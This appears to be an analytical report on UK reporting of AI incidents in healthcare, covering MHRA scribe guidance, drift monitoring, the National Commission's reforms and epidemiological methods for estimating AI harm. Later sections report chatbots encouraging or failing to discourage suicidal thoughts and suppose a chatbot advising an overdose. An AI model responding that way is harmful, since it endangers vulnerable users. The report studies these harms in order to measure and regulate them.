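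In August 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in the English health service, began examining the use of scribes in hospitals (HTN, *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*, 2026). HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says there are signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

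### Which scribes are medical devices

The legal status of scribes was unclear for most of this period. Under NHS England's earlier guidance, which Pulse quoted, a product that only produced a transcript was probably not a medical device, but one that used generative AI to summarise the conversation probably was. In 2025 the MHRA advised GPs to use only registered medical devices. According to the Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a company also had to register its product with the MHRA as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join NHS England's registry of scribe suppliers.

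The MHRA took a narrower view in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance it published on 29 July 2026. Under this guidance, a scribe's status depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it in labels, instructions and advertising.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Summarises the consultation or drafts a letter for review | No |
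| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Summarises only, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Some scribes are medical devices, although some press coverage, including Stanciuc's article, gave the impression that none are. The most familiar uses of scribes, however, now fall outside device law. A company whose product only transcribes and summarises has no duty under the surveillance rules to tell the MHRA that the product confused two drugs.

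This change can't explain the five reports, because it came nearly three months after the period HSJ covered and the suppliers HSJ checked were on NHS England's registry. Earlier confusion about what counted as a device may have discouraged some people from reporting. The new guidance is more likely to affect later counts, when a low number could mean that fewer products are within the scheme's scope.

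BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, partly because the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The RCP argued that a summary involves judgements about what matters, so it can influence a diagnosis even if the manufacturer says it isn't meant to. It also objected that two similar products could face different rules because of how their makers advertise them. The MHRA's own examples support this objection, since two of them describe scribes with identical functions and only the one marketed with medical claims is a device.

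The MHRA's position follows from the legal definition of a medical device, and regulating every program that takes notes in a hospital would be odd. But the RCP is right that the position leaves a gap in oversight, because an omitted word can do the same harm however the product is advertised.

On the day the guidance appeared, NHS England's head of technology and the head of the MHRA wrote to NHS organisations about what it meant for them. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they made users responsible for checking a scribe's output before anyone relies on it. They asked boards to make sure arrangements for reporting incidents were clear, but did not mention the Yellow Card scheme.

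### Gradual faults and silent updates

Better reporting would still miss some kinds of AI failure. The MHRA's workshop on 4 March 2025 dealt with this problem. It was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and companies use real products to explore difficulties in regulating medical AI. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* distinguishes model drift, in which the algorithm itself changes, from data drift, in which its input data changes. Performance can also suffer because clinicians come to trust the software too much to question its answers.

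Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays misses 5% of cancers when hospitals first install it, then 8% after new scanners start producing slightly different images. A hospital that sees 100 cancers a year would have eight misses instead of five. No single miss would look unusual, because everyone knew the program was imperfect, and the hospital could easily attribute the three extra to chance. Across 30 such hospitals there would be 240 misses instead of 150, which is much harder to attribute to chance, but someone would have to collect the results from all 30 and know the total number of cancers. A Yellow Card report describes a single event, and the clinician who could send one would not see any of these misses as worth reporting.

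An update can go unnoticed in a similar way. If a supplier replaces the model behind a scribe, the brand name and the screen may look the same. A doctor who notices a new kind of error may not know that anything has changed, and the Yellow Card form doesn't require a version number. Reports on the old and new versions could then be grouped together, making the new fault harder to spot among the earlier reports. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA addressed part of this problem by asking for contracts that let NHS organisations monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to a supplier's AI model.

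The workshop examined one possible remedy, a dashboard called FAMOS that the company Newton's Tree was testing in two NHS hospitals. It tracks three things:

- the program's outputs over time, which may reveal drift
- how often clinicians agree with the program, since a rise may mean that they have stopped checking it
- the quality of the data going in, so that unusual images or records stand out

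None of these measures can establish that the program made a mistake. More positive results in January might reflect a fault or a bad winter for pneumonia, so the dashboard lets users filter results by medical condition, but someone still has to investigate. The dashboard can also miss a fall in accuracy that affects only one group of patients, because the average may barely change and hospitals' demographic records are often too incomplete to show the difference.

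Participants discussed how large a change should trigger action. One suggestion was that manufacturers should investigate a 5% deviation from the normal level. Another was to set a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. If the threshold for intervention is too low, manufacturers may update their models too often, and participants cited evidence that frequent updates can make drift worse.

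Some participants also feared that reporting every wrong result from diagnostic AI and every clinician's concern to the MHRA would overwhelm the system. The surveillance rules require less. Under the MHRA's guidance, a wrong diagnostic result is an incident if it supports a clinical decision, and the manufacturer needs to report it individually only if it is serious. Manufacturers should record the rest themselves and, if they become more frequent, include them in a trend report.

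That arrangement works only if hospitals and manufacturers talk to each other. A hospital may discover from a later scan that the software missed a tumour, while the manufacturer knows which version was running and whether other hospitals have had the same problem. At the workshop, each side complained that the other did not engage enough.

### What the call for evidence found

The MHRA asked a wider group about these problems on behalf of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body whose final recommendations came out in September 2026. Its call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe people interested in the subject, not the public or the medical profession as a whole.

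The MHRA (2026) reports in its summary of the responses that between 61% and 68% of each main group disagreed that the current framework was sufficient for post-market surveillance. The overall figure was 65%, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Even among industry respondents, the most satisfied group, only 23% thought the framework was sufficient, although they were much more likely than patients to complain that regulation was too restrictive in general.

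The ninth of the summary's ten findings was that incident reporting needs to improve. Health professionals blamed heavy workloads for under-reporting across healthcare, and healthcare providers said it was hard to report consistently in different settings. Several respondents wanted guidance on what to report and a national system for AI incidents, which could reveal patterns across hospitals. One health professional asked for a central system that "mirrors the MHRA Yellow Card system" and would take reports of errors, hallucinations and misdiagnoses. The Yellow Card scheme already takes such reports for AI that counts as a medical device, but according to the same finding, some professionals did not know this. A new system would be most useful for products that device law doesn't cover, such as AI scribes that only summarise.

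An industry organisation wanted surveillance to move from "reactive incident reporting" to continuous monitoring throughout a product's life. The X-ray example supports this argument, although companies also have commercial reasons to prefer their own data to other people's complaints. Continuous monitoring would be less help to the patient whose scribe dropped the word "null", because a dashboard wouldn't show what the original result said. Industry respondents also asked for clearer guidance on how incident reports should fit into the surveillance of AI, which the Airlock workshop had left open a year earlier.

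## The 2026 reforms and what they leave unsolved

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its final report on 10 September 2026, and on 6 October the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations. Several would make reports about medical AI easier to send or more useful to the MHRA, but most are still promises. Even if the government keeps every one, a count of reports won't show how dangerous a product is, and much of the AI that people consult about their health will remain outside the Yellow Card scheme.

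### What the Commission recommended

The Commission concluded that a single check before an AI product goes on sale isn't enough, and it wanted devices to be monitored for as long as they are in use. The measures in HTN's summary include improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, better information sharing, more regular reports on how AI devices perform, and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks.

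The last of these would help with gradual faults, such as an X-ray program that slowly starts to miss more cancers. A drop in accuracy may show up in the program's data before anyone has connected it to a patient, and the new process would let the manufacturer tell the MHRA then. But some manufacturers may prefer not to volunteer bad news. The Commission also recommended fines for companies that break the law, but fines will encourage such reports only if the law requires manufacturers to make them.

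Another recommendation deals with silent updates. The Commission wants the MHRA to find ways of identifying AI devices once they are in use, "including appropriate version control" (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). If the MHRA could look up which version of a program a hospital was running on a given day, it would matter much less that the version number is optional on the Yellow Card form.

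The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a specific AI device, including any adverse incidents. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes this as building on the agency's interactive drug profiles. This would be a big change because in 2024 the MHRA held that the Enterprise Act barred it from naming products. A searchable record of each product would presumably need a change in the law or a different reading of it.

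People who report a problem often hear nothing more about it. In December 2025, the National AI Commission discussed how to give health professionals and hospitals better feedback on the incidents they report, according to its minutes. Feedback doesn't require new powers, and a doctor who learns that a report led to a correction has a reason to report again.

### What has changed and what is still a promise

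Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Step | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Open applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock | MHRA | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | MHRA | By December 2026 |
| Consult on which AI products are devices, and in which risk class | MHRA | 2027 |
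| Publish a roadmap with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | Government | By spring 2027 |

The new phase of the Airlock will test ways of monitoring AI devices after hospitals start using them. The MHRA will work with developers, other regulators and healthcare organisations on the tests and will use the results in later guidance, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Only volunteers take part, so the trial doesn't require anyone else to monitor or report anything.

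The promises about the Yellow Card scheme are less definite. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out first steps for every recommendation but leaves the full timetable to the roadmap. *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the reforms could give patients more opportunities to raise concerns and make reporting easier for professionals. The MHRA's 2030 strategy, published on 14 October, promises simpler Yellow Card reporting. The MHRA appears to be still looking for ideas, since it launched its student essay competition in November.

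A simpler form would help the busy GP who corrects a scribe's mistake and moves on, but only if the scribe is a medical device. The 2027 consultation may therefore matter more than the form. The Commission wanted a clearer definition of a medical device and was concerned that many manufacturers put their own AI products in the lowest-risk class, so regulators know little about the risks. The consultation could bring some scribes that only summarise back within device law, or confirm that they are outside it.

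The government has also promised to improve redress for patients who receive poor care. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, welcomed that promise. Redress is separate from reporting, though, because a Yellow Card report may help protect future patients but doesn't settle an injured patient's claim.

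Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said in the MHRA's press release that the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. That scale is growing quickly. In the Midlands alone, the NHS has agreed a deal to supply an AI scribe, Heidi, to 1,239 GP practices and more than 70,000 clinicians in hospitals and community services. Yellow Card reports about scribes may well increase in 2027 even if the products have not become worse, because more doctors are using them or because the form is easier to fill in.

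### The problem of exposure

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have each drawn 50 reports of harm. People have used A a million times and B 100 million times. Users of A report one in 10 harms, perhaps because it is a hospital product with a safety team, while users of B report only one in 1,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 50 |
| Uses | 1 million | 100 million |
| Reports per million uses | 50 | 0.5 |
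| Share of harms reported | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actual harms | 500 | 50,000 |
| Harms per million uses | 500 | 500 |

The raw counts make the two systems look equally dangerous. Dividing by the number of uses makes A look 100 times worse than B. After also allowing for unreported harms, both have the same rate of 500 per million. The raw counts matched this result only by luck, and they did not show that B had harmed 100 times as many people. Correcting for exposure alone gave a worse answer than no correction because B had more users and they seldom reported harms.

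Exposure should be easier to measure for AI than for medicines. A drug company knows how many packs it has sold but not how many tablets people took, whereas a software supplier can often count every use automatically. The obstacle is getting the supplier to share that count.

The share of harms that people report is harder to find out, but auditing a sample could give an estimate. If clinicians compared 1,000 AI-written notes with recordings of the consultations and found five serious errors, we would expect about 5,000 serious errors in a million consultations. Fifty reports would then represent about 1% of those errors. Because five is a small number, the true total could easily be half or double the estimate, but even a rough figure would be useful.

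The Commission's searchable safety records could mislead people if they list only incidents. The most popular AI scribe would tend to have the longest list, and a company that encouraged its customers to report mistakes would look worse than one that discouraged them. Publishing the number of uses beside the number of reports would correct for popularity, but not for differences in how readily customers report mistakes. The existing drug profiles also show reports rather than rates, but doctors have other evidence about medicines, including clinical trials, whereas a patient looking up an AI product may have only the list.

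### Estimating the trend instead of the rate

Two papers from 2026 use methods from epidemiology to try to get around the problem for AI in general. Both draw mainly on public information, because few places require companies to report AI incidents. The papers share three authors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) start with a question that must specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each has changed.

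They care more about the comparison than the level, because a constant bias cancels out. Suppose system B draws 100 reports from 400 million uses the following year. The number of reports has doubled, but reports per million uses have halved, from 0.5 to 0.25. If users still report one harm in 1,000, the system has become safer per use, and we could tell this without knowing the reporting rate, as long as we knew it hadn't changed. But if users have grown tired of reporting and now report only one harm in 2,000, the system is as dangerous per use as before. The method therefore requires knowing whether the reporting rate has changed, which is slightly easier to find out than the rate itself.

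Mengesha and colleagues use the two trends to put each harm into one of four categories:

| Harm per use | Exposure | Category | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising or flat | Escalating | Investigate urgently, and perhaps regulate |
| Falling or flat | Rising | Mitigating | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Rising or flat | Falling | Concentrating | Protect those still affected |
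| Falling | Falling or flat | Receding | Continue what is working |

They prefer direct measurements, such as official crash records. Without those, they combine partial sources, and if that isn't possible, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, they call the harm unclassifiable instead of estimating it. This rule is sensible because an empty database can otherwise look like evidence of safety.

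Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2024 and 2025. Incident databases were little help. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's database, they counted one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The AI Incident Database gave a count of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, because two of its entries described whole classes of conversations or chatbots rather than individual cases.

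They instead used figures from OpenAI, which had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to their estimate of weekly American users of all chatbots, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's tests to estimate the proportion of bad responses, which was about 60% up to July 2025 and fell to 8% by the last three months of that year.

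| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| With a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Bad responses rose by about 1.7 times while relevant conversations tripled, so each conversation was less likely to include a bad response, but more people received one. Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as mitigating. When their model allows for errors in the estimates, the probability is 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

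The direction of the estimate is plausible, but its figure in the millions is very uncertain. OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations, so the 60% probably overstates how often the chatbot failed in ordinary ones. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, and role-playing chatbots popular with teenagers may behave differently. The calculation was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish some figures.

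The method did worse with deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose how many people they target. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by counting potential targets instead of actual ones, which they consider a weak substitute.

### Judging what stage a harm has reached

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from the way governments handled Covid. Health agencies had incomplete case counts but still had to decide what to do, so they judged which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI harm:

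1. Nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases are growing faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
4. Cases have settled at a high rate, still without effective controls.
5. Cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Cases are rare and mild because the controls work.

A government might respond to the second phase with closer monitoring and to the third with compulsory reporting. A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

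To estimate the phase, Abraham and colleagues first correct the dates of incidents, since news reports can appear months after the event. They then divide the incident count by a measure of exposure and adjust for media attention, using Google searches where attention seems to distort the count. Finally, they use statistical models to look for points where the pattern changes.

Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, which gave them reliable data to compare with the news. The AI Incident Database had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days and no incidents in 57% of months. They concluded that models working from such data could not determine the phase on their own, and recommended that a panel of experts decide, using the models as one source of evidence.

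That conclusion seems right, and their second example, deepfakes, gives another reason for it. They had no count of how many deepfakes people make, so they measured exposure by the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Those bookmarks measure programmers' interest, and a fraudster who makes thousands of fakes may never bookmark any of them. An expert can take that into account, though a panel's judgement is harder to check than a formula.

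People can also give the judgement more weight than the evidence supports. The AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud a default business model, and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

The MHRA is in a better position than these researchers. It can already require manufacturers to say how many devices are on the market when they report a trend, and regular performance reports could add the number of uses. It also has expert committees to interpret the data. AI outside device law usually has no comparable regulator.

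### AI that isn't a medical device

A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it to explain a test result or suggest a dose. Such use is common, at least in the United States. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. About 72% of those users had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider.

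Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and they end up in hospital. They could send the MHRA a Yellow Card report, but the MHRA would presumably record it under the drug and mention the chatbot only in the description. They could also complain to the chatbot's company. An existing regulator might deal with part of a case like this. The Information Commissioner, for example, would deal with it if the chatbot had leaked the person's medical history, but bad advice isn't a data breach.

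As of December 2026, Britain still appears to have no body responsible for collecting reports about such systems. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May, only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring reports of incidents specific to AI, and that no other jurisdiction even encouraged voluntary reports. The government's first steps in October were about AI medical devices. In December 2025 the commissioners had discussed oversight of AI sold directly to consumers. A new definition of a medical device might eventually cover more health chatbots, but it would be hard to stretch it to every chatbot that can answer a medical question.

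The foreign laws would be little help to the patient in Leeds either. California's law applies to a handful of companies developing the most advanced models, and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. New York's, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. The EU's duties cover serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but the reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them.

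In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed a legal duty for AI companies to report serious incidents. This would help with failures that companies discover in their own systems, but it would not cover the overdose in Leeds unless the patient told the company and the company regarded one overdose as serious. Britain would therefore also need a way for the public to report incidents.

Such a channel would suit some harms better than others. Mengesha and colleagues think individual reports work poorly for harms that are very widespread or too private to report, and that those harms require surveys and companies' own data. Someone in distress is unlikely to fill in a form about a chatbot's reply. The overdose is much easier to report because it has a dose, a date, a hospital record and probably a saved conversation.
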